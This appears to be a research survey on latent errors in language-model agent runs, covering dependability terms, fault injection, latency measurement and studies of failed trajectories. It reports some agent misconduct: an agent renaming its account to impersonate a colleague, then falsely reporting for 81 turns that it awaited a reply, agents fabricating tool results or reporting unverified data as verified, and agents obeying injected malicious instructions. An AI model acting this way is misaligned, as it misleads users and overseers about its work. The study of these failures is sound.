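# Faults That Surface Late in AI Agent Tasks: Latent Errors, Credit Assignment and Learning to Check

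## What are a fault, a latent error and a failure in an agent's run?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by letting a large language model choose actions one after another. The model reads the task and picks a tool, such as a database query, a web search or a payment service. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing again. An action and its result make up a step, and one attempt at a task, from first step to last, is a run, or trajectory. A run may take five steps or several hundred.

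In a long run, an error may cause harm only many steps after it occurs. For example, a tool may return a wrong figure early on that looks ordinary and does no harm until a much later step depends on it. This delay makes it hard to find out afterwards what went wrong. It also makes it hard to train an agent to do better, because training often scores only the outcome of the whole run, which does not show which step was at fault.

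Researchers study these cases partly by fault injection, which means planting a known fault in a working system and recording what follows. They then know where the trouble began, which they would have to work out from the log of a real failure. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, wrapped the tools of an existing benchmark in software that interferes at one chosen point in a run. A call may time out, a tool may vanish from the agent's list, or a tool may reject a parameter name as if it had been renamed. In the remaining condition, the call succeeds but returns a number changed by 20 to 60 percent, a list missing one element, or a field with altered content. The tool's own records stay correct and later calls behave normally, so an agent that asked again would get the right answer.

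### From fault to failure

Fault, error and failure have distinct meanings in dependable computing, the field concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, although in everyday speech they are near synonyms. Agent researchers have adopted the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) gave in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which grew out of work on terminology that a joint committee of two professional bodies began in 1980.

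The service a system delivers is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A **failure** is the event, at a particular moment, in which that service departs from correct service. An **error** is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and it can last. A **fault** is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", so somebody has to judge what the cause was and may be wrong.

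A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. For example, a bug in the code that handles leap years is dormant most of the time. An error is detected once a message or signal indicates its presence. A **latent error** is one that is present but not detected.

Avižienis and colleagues link the terms in a chain. A dormant fault causes an error when some input or circumstance triggers it (activation). The computation then turns one wrong value into others (propagation), and the system fails when a wrong value reaches the interface where users receive the service. That failure is a fault for any system that depends on the first one (causation), so the chain can begin again there. The chain often stops before a failure, because many errors never reach the interface.

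Correct service is harder to define for an agent than for a disk drive, because a user's request may be the only specification. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's specification as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is a test of the outcome, *I* the set of conditions that must hold, *A* the set of actions the agent may take, and *B* its resource budget. A failure is any violation of the specification, so an agent can fail even if it reaches the outcome, for instance by taking an action outside *A*. An error is a deviation in state, as in the older definition, and a fault is a "candidate" cause.

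### Where the system ends

Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where we draw the line around the system. Avižienis and colleagues call this line the system boundary and everything outside it the environment. Each component is itself a system with its own components, down to the level where the analyst stops looking inside. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) applies this idea to cars, where the sensor, the controller and the actuator can each count as a system with the rest as its environment. A broken sensor is then an internal fault of the car, and the wrong readings it sends are an external fault for the controller.

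In the same way, a tool's wrong answer is a failure of the tool and an external fault for the agent that called it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) places the boundary between tool and agent at the exchange of request and result under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool server fails there if, for example, it returns an error instead of a result, takes too long, or breaks the agreed format. Experimenters can inject faults at this exchange without changing the server's internals.

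Faults can also start inside the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They trace the episode to the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The false premise that Alex Turner had received the question stayed in the agent's context, and this error did the lasting damage.

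Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can cause an error only where the system already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. In an agent, the obvious candidate is the lack of any check on what its tools return. They add that the less a system does to tolerate another system's failures, the more it trusts that system, perhaps without anyone having considered it. It is debatable whether every missing check should count as a fault, since an agent that read everything twice would be slow and expensive, and most of its second readings would only confirm the first.

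### A stock order, step by step

Suppose a company uses an agent to keep 500 units of a product in stock, and the database lists 410. The stock tool has a flaw. When the database responds slowly, the tool uses an old copy of the data without warning. At step 3 the database is slow, and the tool returns 140. The agent then works on other parts of the job, such as comparing suppliers. At step 21 it computes the order needed to bring the stock to 500 and gets 360 instead of 90, and at step 22 it places the order. At step 30 the warehouse rejects the delivery because it has no room for 770 units.

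| Step | Event | For the tool | For the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 | The flaw is in the tool's code | Dormant fault | No effect |
| 3 | The tool returns 140, not 410 | Activation, error and failure | External fault; a latent error begins |
| 4–20 | 140 stays in the agent's context | A second read would return 410 | Latent error |
| 21 | The agent computes 360, not 90 | Not involved | First use; the error propagates |
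| 22 | The agent places the order | Not involved | Failure |
| 30 | The warehouse rejects the delivery | Not involved | Detection |

The agent's error begins at step 3, well before the sum at step 21. The sum is correct arithmetic on a wrong input, so a check of the calculation would have passed. A check for damage to the stored figure would also have passed, because 140 is exactly what the tool sent. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's state is partly a matter of meaning, and that an item in it can be intact and still wrong.

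The failure comes at step 22 because that is when the agent places the order and its mistake reaches somebody else. If the agent cancelled the order at step 23, the 2004 definitions would count this as a failure followed by a restoration of service. But if the specification covered only the final stock level, the same run would contain no failure, so the timing of a failure depends partly on what the user asked for. It also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the whole company, agent and warehouse together, the wrong order is still an internal error at step 22, and the warehouse catches it by refusing the order before any customer suffers.

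Between steps 22 and 30 the error is still latent, even though it has already caused a failure, because "latent" means undetected. The failure occurs 19 steps after the error starts and detection occurs 27 steps after, so a figure for error latency means little unless the reader knows which delay it measures.

At any step from 4 to 20, one more call to the stock tool would have returned 410. Until the agent makes that call, the correct figure is only in the database, and nothing in the agent's context contradicts 140. Even when contrary evidence is in its context, an agent may not act on it. Wang and colleagues found runs in which an agent acknowledged such evidence and continued unchanged. In one, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Correcting such an error requires removing the wrong value as well as noticing it.

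### When the error does no harm

Small changes to the example would make the wrong figure harmless. The manager might cancel the reorder at step 15, so the agent never needs a stock level. The agent might call the same tool again at step 12 for a monthly report, receive 410, and use the newer figure without mentioning the difference. Or the instruction might be to order one pallet whenever stock falls below 500, in which case 140 and 410 lead to the same order.

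In all these versions the tool fails at step 3 as before, and the agent's state is wrong for a while. The error is **masked** because either the service never needs the wrong part of the state or a correct value overwrites it in time. Avižienis and colleagues describe both cases, but they use "fault masking" to mean a deliberate technique in which spare capacity compensates for a fault, for instance by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. A masked error in the stock example is harmless only because of how that run happened to go, and the same error may cause a failure in the next run.

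A masked error is also different from a dormant fault, which produces no error. In Kraishan's experiment, two of the injected faults, the missing tool and the renamed parameter, could take effect only if the agent called the affected tool, which happened in 71 and 74 percent of trials. The fault stayed dormant in the rest, and Kraishan excluded those trials from the analysis. With a masked error, the agent receives the wrong value, and only the later part of the run shows that it did not matter. A good final result is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong along the way.

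### Why "latent fault" usually means a latent error

People often use "latent fault" for cases like the stock order, but the phrase mixes two pairs of terms. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, a set of slides based on the 2004 paper, describes faults as dormant or active and errors as latent or detected. The flaw in the stock tool became active at step 3. The latent error was the wrong figure it left in the agent's context, which stayed hidden until step 30.

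Testing the tool can uncover a dormant fault before any agent calls it. But once the agent has read 140, repairing the tool won't fix that run, because the old figure stays in the context until the agent reads the stock again or somebody corrects it.

Car makers use "latent fault" as a technical term with a different meaning. It appears in ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles (ISO, 2018). The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering's glossary entry, *ISO 26262*, defines a latent fault as a multiple-point fault that is neither detected by a safety mechanism "nor perceived by the driver within the multiple ...". A multiple-point fault leads to a dangerous failure only in combination with other, independent faults. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip manufacturer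 Microchip, explains that a latent fault does not make the car unsafe by itself, and gives the example of a failed detection circuit. Nobody notices the failure until the part the circuit was supposed to monitor also fails.

The wrong stock figure does not fit this definition, because it needed no second, independent fault to produce a bad order. A closer match would be a script that should block orders too large for the warehouse but stopped running last month. The stopped script does no damage until an oversized order comes through.

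### Silence is one thing, delay another

A fault is explicit if it produces a signal, such as an error message, and silent if the result is well formed but wrong. Writers on agents have several names for the silent kind. Kraishan contrasts "loud" failures with "quiet" ones. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, uses "silent errors" for plausible but wrong intermediate values that come without a failure signal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), on a personal-assistant system in continuous use since March 2026, uses "fail-plausible" for failures that mislead observers. In the 2004 vocabulary, a tool that returns 140 without warning has an unsignaled failure. A "silent failure" in that vocabulary means that the system delivers no service at all, which is nearly the opposite.

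None of these names implies a delay. If the agent in the stock example had computed its order at step 4 and placed it at step 5, the fault would have been just as silent, but the harm would have been almost immediate. A fault that is visible at once can also cause harm much later. Suppose the tool returns an error message at step 3, and the agent notes that the stock level is unavailable and turns to the suppliers. At step 21, 18 steps after the error message, it fills the gap with a zero and orders 500 units.

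A silent fault gives the agent little reason to look again. A delay puts more steps between the wrong value and its effect, so more work may depend on that value, but it also leaves time in which a second look would still help. That time is 17 steps in the original story and would be zero if the agent computed its order at step 4. An experiment that varies only silence or only delay therefore can't be used to draw conclusions about the other. Kraishan's procedure sets the earliest step at which a fault can enter but not when the agent will need the affected value, so its comparison of loud and quiet faults measures the effect of silence, not delay.

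## How is the delay between an error and its effect measured in computer systems?

Engineers measured how long errors stayed hidden in computers long before language-model agents existed. To do this, they had to decide which events mark the start and end of the delay. A machine's failure log doesn't help with either decision, because it records when somebody noticed a problem but not when the problem began, and it omits errors that nobody has noticed.

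### Two delays and two ways to stop the clock

Chillarege (1986), in *Fault and Error Latency Under Real Workload*, divides the delay into two parts. The paper's example is a memory bit that sticks at 1. If the bit is supposed to hold a 1 at that point, the memory's contents are still correct. When a program later writes a 0 there, the bit stays at 1, and the memory now contains an error. The failure occurs when a program reads that word and gets the wrong content. **Fault latency** is the time from the fault to the error, and **error latency** is the time from the error to the failure. Chillarege calls their sum the total latency. If the bit had held a 0 when it stuck at 1, the error would have begun at once and the fault latency would be zero.

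In the stock example from the previous section, the flaw in the tool's code may have had a fault latency of months, because it had no effect until a slow database triggered it. The delay for the agent is all error latency, because the tool's wrong answer puts a wrong figure into the agent's context as soon as it arrives.

Authors disagree about where error latency ends. Chillarege defines it as ending at the failure, but when he measures it in memory he ends it at detection. The two coincide there because the computer he studied stores an error-correcting code with each word, a few extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit when a program reads the word. The hardware therefore detects the error at the first read, which is when the failure would occur without the code. Shin and Lee (1986), in *Measurement and Application of Fault Latency*, also end the interval at detection,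 and other writers of the period called the same interval "detection time". The choice matters for the stock order, where the latency is 19 steps if it ends at the failure and 27 if it ends at detection.

### The procedure

An experiment usually begins with a clean run, in which the researcher starts the system from a known state, gives it a fixed workload and records what it does. The researcher then restores the starting state, runs the same workload again and injects one fault at a moment chosen in advance. During this second run, the researcher logs the first visible deviation from the clean run, such as a wrong output, a crash or an alarm. The time between the injection and that deviation is one measurement. Hundreds or thousands of repetitions, with faults in different places and at different moments, give a distribution of delays.

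The comparison with a clean run is essential for errors that raise no alarm. Amel Solouki, Angizi and Violante (2024), in *Dependability in Embedded Systems*, distinguish faults that crash or hang a processor from silent data corruption, in which the program continues but its memory or final output is wrong. An observer can log a crash without knowing the right output, but needs that output to recognise silent corruption.

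The measured latency also depends on what the researcher observes. For the same error, comparing every value the program writes to memory will reveal a deviation far earlier than comparing only the final output, so a short latency may simply be due to closer observation.

### Errors that never surface

Many injected errors produce no visible effect before the experiment ends. Suppose the agent's run in the stock example had stopped at step 15, with the figure 140 still in its context and no order placed. The error began at step 3, so we know only that its latency to failure exceeds 12 steps. Statisticians call this a **censored** observation, meaning that it gives only a lower limit on the delay.

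The tempting shortcut is to average only the errors that surfaced. This biases the mean downwards, because the errors that take longest are the ones most likely to outlast the experiment. A survival curve avoids the problem by estimating, for each moment, the share of errors that have not yet caused a failure. It uses the censored cases for as long as they were under observation and then drops them from the count. The usual version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is

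*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of errors still under observation just before step *i*, *d*ᵢ is the number that cause a failure at that step, and the product runs over all steps up to *t*. The invented data below follow ten errors for at most 30 steps each.

| Steps after the error began | Still under observation | Failures | Runs that ended without failure | Estimated share without failure |
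|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 60% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 45% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 30% |

At step 10, one of the four remaining errors causes a failure, so the estimate falls from 60 percent to three quarters of that, or 45 percent. The six errors that caused failures have a mean latency of 7.3 steps and a median of 5. The estimated share of errors without a failure first falls below half at step 10. The area under the curve gives an average of 14.9 failure-free steps out of the first 30, about twice the mean for the six errors alone.

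The method assumes that the two runs that ended at step 8 would otherwise have gone on like the rest. That assumption fails if they ended early for a reason connected with the error, for instance because the wrong value led the agent to think the job was done. A masked error has been overwritten and can never cause a failure, whereas an error still present when a run ends might have caused one later. Counting masked errors as censored would therefore overstate how many errors eventually do harm, so careful experimenters report them as a separate outcome.

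### From eight hours to ten cycles

The best-known measurements of error latency come from a VAX 11/780 computer at the University of Illinois that 20 to 25 people used at once in busy hours. *Measurement-Based Analysis of Error Latency* (Chillarege and Iyer, 1987) simulated memory errors using recordings of the computer's ordinary work. Hardware probes sampled its memory traffic, about every 40 seconds according to Chillarege's thesis. The researchers then picked random addresses in the region that held the operating system, supposed that a bit had flipped there at a given time, and searched the recording for the next read of that address. If they found none, they counted a miss. Because the recording was a sample, they treated neighbouring addresses as a group and accepted a read of any of them.

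Chillarege reports a mean latency of 8 hours 3 minutes for errors that began at midnight and 44 minutes for those that began at noon. The computer was nearly idle for most of the night, so few programs read the damaged words. The number of errors discovered rose sharply at about eight in the morning, when staff arrived. Chillarege and Iyer report that latency was 10 times as long under low workload as under high workload.

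Censoring may explain part of that ratio. The mean leaves out nearly a quarter of the midnight errors, which went undetected. Both histograms in the thesis also end at about 2 p.m., 14 hours after the midnight errors began but only two hours after the noon ones. If recording stopped then, the noon mean could not include an error that took three hours to surface. The midnight mean would also be too low. It rises to about 9.5 hours if the undetected errors are counted at 14 hours, the least they could have taken.

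Comparing the first hour is fairer, because errors in both groups had at least that long to surface. About 10 percent of the detected midnight errors came to light within an hour, against 70 percent of the detected noon errors. If undetected errors are included, the two groups would be equal only if the noon recording had missed almost nine errors in ten. The effect of workload is therefore probably real, though its size is less certain than the means suggest.

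Some errors stayed hidden for days. Chillarege and Iyer found that 70 percent of errors were discovered on the day they began, 82 percent by the end of the next day and 91 percent by the end of the third. The share missed in a day ranged from 9 to 80 percent across regions of memory, depending on how often programs used them, so Chillarege advises against quoting an average without stating the region and how long the observation lasted.

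Chillarege also computed the hazard rate, which is the chance that an error surfaces in the next short interval if it has stayed hidden so far. In the notation above, it is *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ divided by the length of the interval. If the hazard rate were constant, latencies would follow an exponential distribution, as many reliability models assume for convenience. Chillarege found that it changed with the workload. It rose about as much on the second day as on the first, although only some 30 percent of the errors were left, so an error that had stayed hidden for a day could still surface the next busy morning and was no less likely to do so.

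Shin and Lee found a smoother pattern on the Fault Tolerant Multiprocessor, a special-purpose machine. They estimated fault latency, the delay before a fault produces an error. Mean latency varied widely between the processor's circuits. The hazard rates were monotone, meaning that each only rose or only fell with time, so Shin and Lee fitted Gamma and Weibull curves to them. The two results are compatible, because Shin and Lee's machine had no daily cycle of user activity and they measured a different part of the delay. Chillarege cautions that their method gives only an upper bound, because it cannot establish exactly when a fault becomes active.

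His own measurements of fault latency, from repeated scans of the VAX's memory, show why the two parts are worth separating. For 960 simulated faults at 9:30 a.m., a bit stuck at 0 took an average of 70 minutes to produce an error, and a bit stuck at 1 took 15. He attributes this difference to the large blocks of zeros that programs leave in memory, where a bit stuck at 0 does no harm. Errors from bits stuck at 0 then lasted about 21 minutes before the next write to that word, which also triggers the computer's error check, while those from bits stuck at 1 lasted 45. The total delays, 91 and 60 minutes, don't show this reversal.

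Latency is much shorter inside a processor. The VAX's control store is a small memory that holds the elementary operations from which the processor builds each instruction. Chillarege found a mean error latency there of 310 clock cycles. Each recording held 1,024 addresses, so he could not observe latencies much above 1,000 cycles, and the mean again excludes the slowest cases.

The operating system can fail just as quickly. Gu, Kalbarczyk and colleagues (2003), in *Characterization of Linux Kernel Behavior under Errors*, injected more than 35,000 errors into the instructions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Nearly 40 percent of the crashes came within 10 processor cycles, and fewer than 10 percent involved an error that had spread. The experiment favours short delays because it targeted the kernel functions that run most often and altered the instructions themselves.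 A damaged instruction takes effect the next time it runs, whereas damaged data may have no effect until a program uses it. Crash latency also excludes errors that produced wrong results without crashing the kernel.

In *Understanding large system failures*, Chillarege and Bowen (1989) injected faults into a commercial transaction-processing system, and only 16 percent of them caused a total loss of the main service. The rest included errors they called potential hazards, which did no harm in the short term but caused a catastrophic failure once the system changed its operating state. A researcher who stopped observing before that change would have counted these errors as harmless. Chillarege and Bowen judged that operators could have used the delay to repair at least 41 percent of the errors before total failure.

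More recent work on operating systems looks for a wider range of effects. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection based Failure Analysis of three CentOS-like Operating Systems*, compared three Linux distributions and measured loss of speed as well as failure rates, so they could detect faults that slowed the system without stopping it. They point out that artificial bugs planted in code usually stay dormant, which wastes most of an experiment. They instead altered the values that pass through the kernel's internal functions, so that an error starts at once. This removes fault latency and leaves error latency as the only delay to measure, although their results cover how severe the effects were, not how long they took to appear.

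### Damaged weights beneath an agent

The same kind of experiment can target the hardware that runs a language model. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the billions of numbers that make up a model, and left the damage in place for the whole run. Common error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. They ran each of 218 tasks from three benchmarks 8 to 13 times without the damage and 15 to 25 times with it, for a total of 6,814 runs.

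Many of the damaged runs still went well. On HomeBench, a set of smart-home tasks, the share of exactly correct answers from Rubey and colleagues' main model fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent. Agents could recover from a visible mistake only in AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents and the only one of the three benchmarks with several turns. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake there. In a "token storm", the model repeats a single token (a word or part of a word) until it reaches its output limit, and no agent recovered from one. Agents recovered from 3.3 to 25.9 percent of malformed tool calls, depending on the model, for example by comparing the rejected call with the tool's description and trying again. One model had a malformed-call rate of 61.4 percent, but without a matching rate for clean runs it is hard to know how much of that the damage caused.

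Damaged runs produced 38 percent more output tokens on average. Rubey and colleagues attribute this increase to recovery, but recovery can explain only a small part of it. Runs with token storms accounted for 96 percent of the extra tokens, and agents never recovered from those storms.

Some damaged runs looked normal but contained a wrong number, an unjustified change to a transaction or a message sent to the wrong place. In one case, Rubey and colleagues reran AgentDojo with a single damaged weight. The agent's task success rate barely changed, from 56 to 58 percent, so checking only whether the tasks were done would not have revealed a problem. But its rate of obeying malicious instructions hidden in the material it read rose from 31 to 43 percent, and from 57 to 92 percent on the tasks set in a workplace chat program.

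Rubey and colleagues report the kinds of mistake and the rates of recovery, but not the turn at which a run first went wrong. Two of the benchmarks had only one turn, so no delay in steps was possible. An AgentDojo log could show when a run first went wrong, but the delay measured would be the latency of a permanent fault that affects every call to the model, not that of a single wrong tool result that arrives once and then stays in the context.

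### What carries over to agents

Much of the method applies directly to AI agents. An experimenter who injects a wrong tool result knows the step at which the error began, and can state which event ends the latency measurement, how long the observation lasted and how many errors never surfaced. The VAX results suggest that the latency of an agent's error will depend less on the error itself than on when the task next needs the wrong value.

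Chillarege and Iyer's shortcut of supposing errors in an earlier recording does not work for language-model agents. It worked for computers because a damaged word has no influence until a program reads it, so the recorded activity would have been the same up to that point. A language model processes its whole context every time it chooses an action. In the stock example, the model reads the figure 140 at step 4, which might alter its choices long before it first calculates with the figure at step 21. The experimenter therefore has to inject the error into a live run. Reading an error also does not by itself detect it for an agent, because no error-correcting code flags a wrong stock level.

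Steps are also a poor unit of time. One step may be a database query that takes a second, and another a software test suite that takes an hour. An agent that combines three queries in one action will have a shorter latency in steps than one that runs them separately, although both do the same work. Researchers who measure distances in failed agent runs also count steps, so their figures are easiest to compare between agents that use the same harness and tools.

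Randomness is the main difficulty in measuring this delay in AI agents. A conventional program usually behaves the same way each time it gets the same input, so the first difference between a clean run and a run with an injected error is good evidence that the error has taken effect. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so two clean runs of the same agent may differ at the second step, and the first difference in the log is weak evidence. One remedy is to trace the fact that the error changed and find the first action that depends on it. Another is to make many clean and many injected runs and plot a survival curve for each group, showing the share of runs that have not yet failed at each step. If 20 percent of clean runs and 50 percent of injected runs have failed by step 30, the difference of 30 percentage points estimates how much the error had raised the failure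 rate by that step, even though nobody can tell which of the failed injected runs would have failed without it.

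## How long do errors stay hidden in failed agent runs, and can their origin be found?

When an agent goes wrong on its own, someone has to read the log and judge which step the error began at. In 2026 two groups of researchers did this for a combined total of nearly 1,300 failed runs, and both concluded that the error usually began early. But they measured the delay to different events, so their figures are not directly comparable.

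### From the origin to the final answer

Wang and colleagues took most of their runs from Who&When, a public dataset of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents to answer questions that need web searches and similar research. Engineers designed one kind of team by hand, with an orchestrator (an agent that plans and delegates) directing four specialists, and software assembled the other kind for each question. For each run, the annotator marked an origin and a symptom. The origin is the earliest candidate fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The symptom is the step where the team gave the failing output as final, or the end of the run if there was no such step.

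In the 88 Who&When runs analysed, the median origin of the error came 18 percent of the way through the run. The distance from origin to symptom had a median of 5.5 steps, a mean of 17.9 and a maximum of 126. The mean is much higher than the median partly because the hand-built team had longer runs and its errors took longer to show. Its median run length was 33 steps and its median distance was 18, compared with 9 and 5 for the automatic teams. Two thirds of the runs came from automatic teams, so the overall medians mostly describe short runs, where 18 percent of the way through is about the second step.

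Both definitions lengthen the distance. The annotator chose the earliest fault that led to the failure, and the symptom comes at or near the end of the run whatever happened in between. Suppose the agent in the stock order wrote a closing report at step 40. The rule would place the symptom there, 37 steps after the wrong figure arrived, although the error's latency was 19 steps to failure and 27 to detection. The distance therefore measures how long the run lasted after it first went wrong, which is an upper limit on how long the error took to do harm.

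Of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When, 26 (45 percent) stopped for an unrelated reason. The model provider's content filter, which blocks text it classes as unsafe, rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these runs, the script around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the text of all 184 logs, so the count does not depend on anyone's judgement. In their own sample, 55 percent of the hand-built runs ended with an answer that no agent had written. Because the crash determined when those runs stopped, their distances are censored, and some of the agents might have corrected the error if they had continued.

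One instance of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, identified the origins by reading each run and filling in the form. Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators on the same form, but they compared its origins with the steps that people had marked as decisive when Who&When was compiled. The two matched exactly in 45 percent of runs and were within one step of each other in 59 percent. Agreement within one step was 66 percent for the automatic teams, though two steps picked at random from a nine-step run would be that close about 31 percent of the time. Agreement was only 45 percent for the longer hand-built runs, where the delay matters most.

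### Evidence that nobody used

Counterevidence is information visible to the agent that is enough to contradict the wrong value or belief. Wang and colleagues looked for something close to this and found it in 68 of their 95 failed runs (72 percent), a total that includes seven runs from a second dataset. In 32 of the 68, the contradicting observation or message was already in the log when the fault occurred. An agent acted on the evidence in 7 runs. It went unused in 88 percent of the 68 runs: in 41 it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on.

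An annotator who knows that a run failed can find a contradiction that was one line among thousands for the agent. Still, the finding shows that many of these errors stayed hidden because the agent overlooked information it already had. The stock order is different, because only another call to the tool could have contradicted the figure of 140.

That difference is typical of the data. Of the 95 origins, only one was a fault in an external system, and seven were faults in the interface between agent and tool. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42 percent, and fabrications, such as reporting the result of a lookup that no agent had done, for 26 percent. These runs are therefore better evidence about agents' own errors than about wrong tool results. The cases most similar to a wrong tool result are the ten runs in which an agent misread or dropped a correct observation.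 In those runs the symptom appeared a median of 8.5 steps after the error, compared with 5 for fabrications. Misreadings may take longer to surface, but fabrications were also much more common in the automatic teams, whose runs were short anyway, which could also explain the gap.

In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong belief and reused it during the delay. Reuse looks much rarer when measured per action. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked the plans of agents that search the web and write reports, and counted planned actions that were plausible in themselves but rested on an earlier invented claim. These made up between 0.2 and 1.8 percent of planned actions for the five agents they could assess. The two results are compatible because one such action is enough to put a whole run into Wang and colleagues' count, and Zhan and colleagues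 did not count the reuse of a claim in later summaries.

### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. They combined seven models with three harnesses and kept the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations had completed, whether or not the result was right. This left 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed. They marked three steps in each failed run:

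- the **decisive error**, which determined the eventual failure and need not be the first error in the run;
- **lock-in**, after which they saw no successful recovery;
- the **first observable sign** of the error, such as an error message or a failed test.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first sign of failure at about step 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that signs of failure typically emerge around ten steps after the decisive error.

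That figure compares two medians, which can mislead. The medians for the decisive error and lock-in are about five steps apart, yet the median interval between them within a run is only one step. In 39 percent of failed runs the agent had no step in which to recover, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The typical delay from decisive error to first sign within a run could likewise be well below ten steps. The figure also leaves out the runs that never showed a sign, in which the error stayed hidden to the end.

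In one of their cases, an agent running on GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed but printed nothing, just as a successful move would, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built the whole site in the wrong folder and saw its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. This is very similar to the stock order, since the result looked normal and one quick command (printing the name of the current folder) would have exposed the error at any point in between.

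Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6 of that run, but the agent could presumably have moved the files to the right folder at step 20, or even after the error message. Lock-in means only that this agent did not recover in this run, as they acknowledge by calling such errors "empirically" unrecoverable. A second attempt from the same point might have gone differently, so the one-step median is not the time an outside check has to save the run.

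Their labels have more human input than those of Wang and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each annotation, then two people read the complete run and decided the final labels. The two agreed closely on the three steps, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Some of that agreement may come from starting with the same draft.

### How far the two studies agree

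Both studies put the origin in roughly the first quarter of the run. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run had 27 steps. The delays differ because the studies measured to different end points. If Zhao and colleagues had counted to the end of the run, as Wang and colleagues in effect did, their delay would have been about 20 steps instead of 9, again subtracting medians. That is close to the 18 steps for the hand-built teams, whose runs were about as long.

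Errors may start early partly because of the tasks. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label every step in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents as correct, neutral or incorrect. On two sets of research questions, a large share of first errors came at step 1, often because the agent called a tool in the wrong format or had no workable search plan. One of these sets, GAIA, also supplied questions for Who&When. On a benchmark of long customer-service conversations, the first error tended to come later, often when the agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request. Agents in that setting could work correctly for many steps before going wrong, so delays measured on research questions would be a poor guide to delays there.

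### What failed runs leave out

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. If an agent repairs an error, or never needs the wrong value, the run may succeed and be left out of the sample. Errors noticed quickly are the most likely to be missing, so a sample of failures overrepresents errors that stayed hidden for a long time.

The selection also weakens one of the more striking results. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, and no response fully removed the error. But the annotator recorded the fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and an error that had been fully removed could hardly have been that fault. The result helps show how agents fail to recover, for example by changing the next action but keeping the belief that caused the problem, but it can't show how often recovery fails.

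Zhao and colleagues also found that in 71 percent of the 610 successful runs, or about 430, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Each of the 1,184 failed runs contains a decisive error by definition, so about 27 percent of all runs with an error ended in success. Recovery took a median of 5 steps in successful runs, while unsuccessful attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12.

Signs of trouble appeared in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones. Where signs appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92 percent of successful runs and 37 percent of failed ones. So finding such signs in a failed run is weak evidence that the run was unusual, and how the agent responded matters more. The gap in response rates is probably too large, however, because Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. In a failed run, that meant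 before lock-in, at about step 12. A successful run has no lock-in, so its agent presumably had the whole run to respond.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found a similar overall recovery rate in 2,518 runs of coding, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. After its first mistake, an agent still solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs. The two results are not independent, because most of these runs also come from Terminal-Bench and both groups drew on the same public collection. Recovery varied widely by kind of task. Agents that repaired real software solved 72 percent of tasks after a first mistake, although their reasoning missed the mistake in 76 percent of cases. Agents doing terminal tasks usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 percent of tasks.

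Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software projects come with tests, and a failing test exposes an error the agent missed, while a passing one confirms the repair. They call these results directional because they come from smaller samples. If the explanation is right, how long an error stays hidden depends heavily on whether the environment provides feedback that reveals it, and a sample of failed runs will include few cases where such feedback came promptly.

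### Which step should count as the origin?

Who&When includes a human label for the decisive step of each run. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), a study of failures in coding agents, defines this step formally. A step in a failed run is decisive if replacing it with some alternative, while keeping all earlier steps the same, would have led to success. If several steps qualify, the earliest gets the label.

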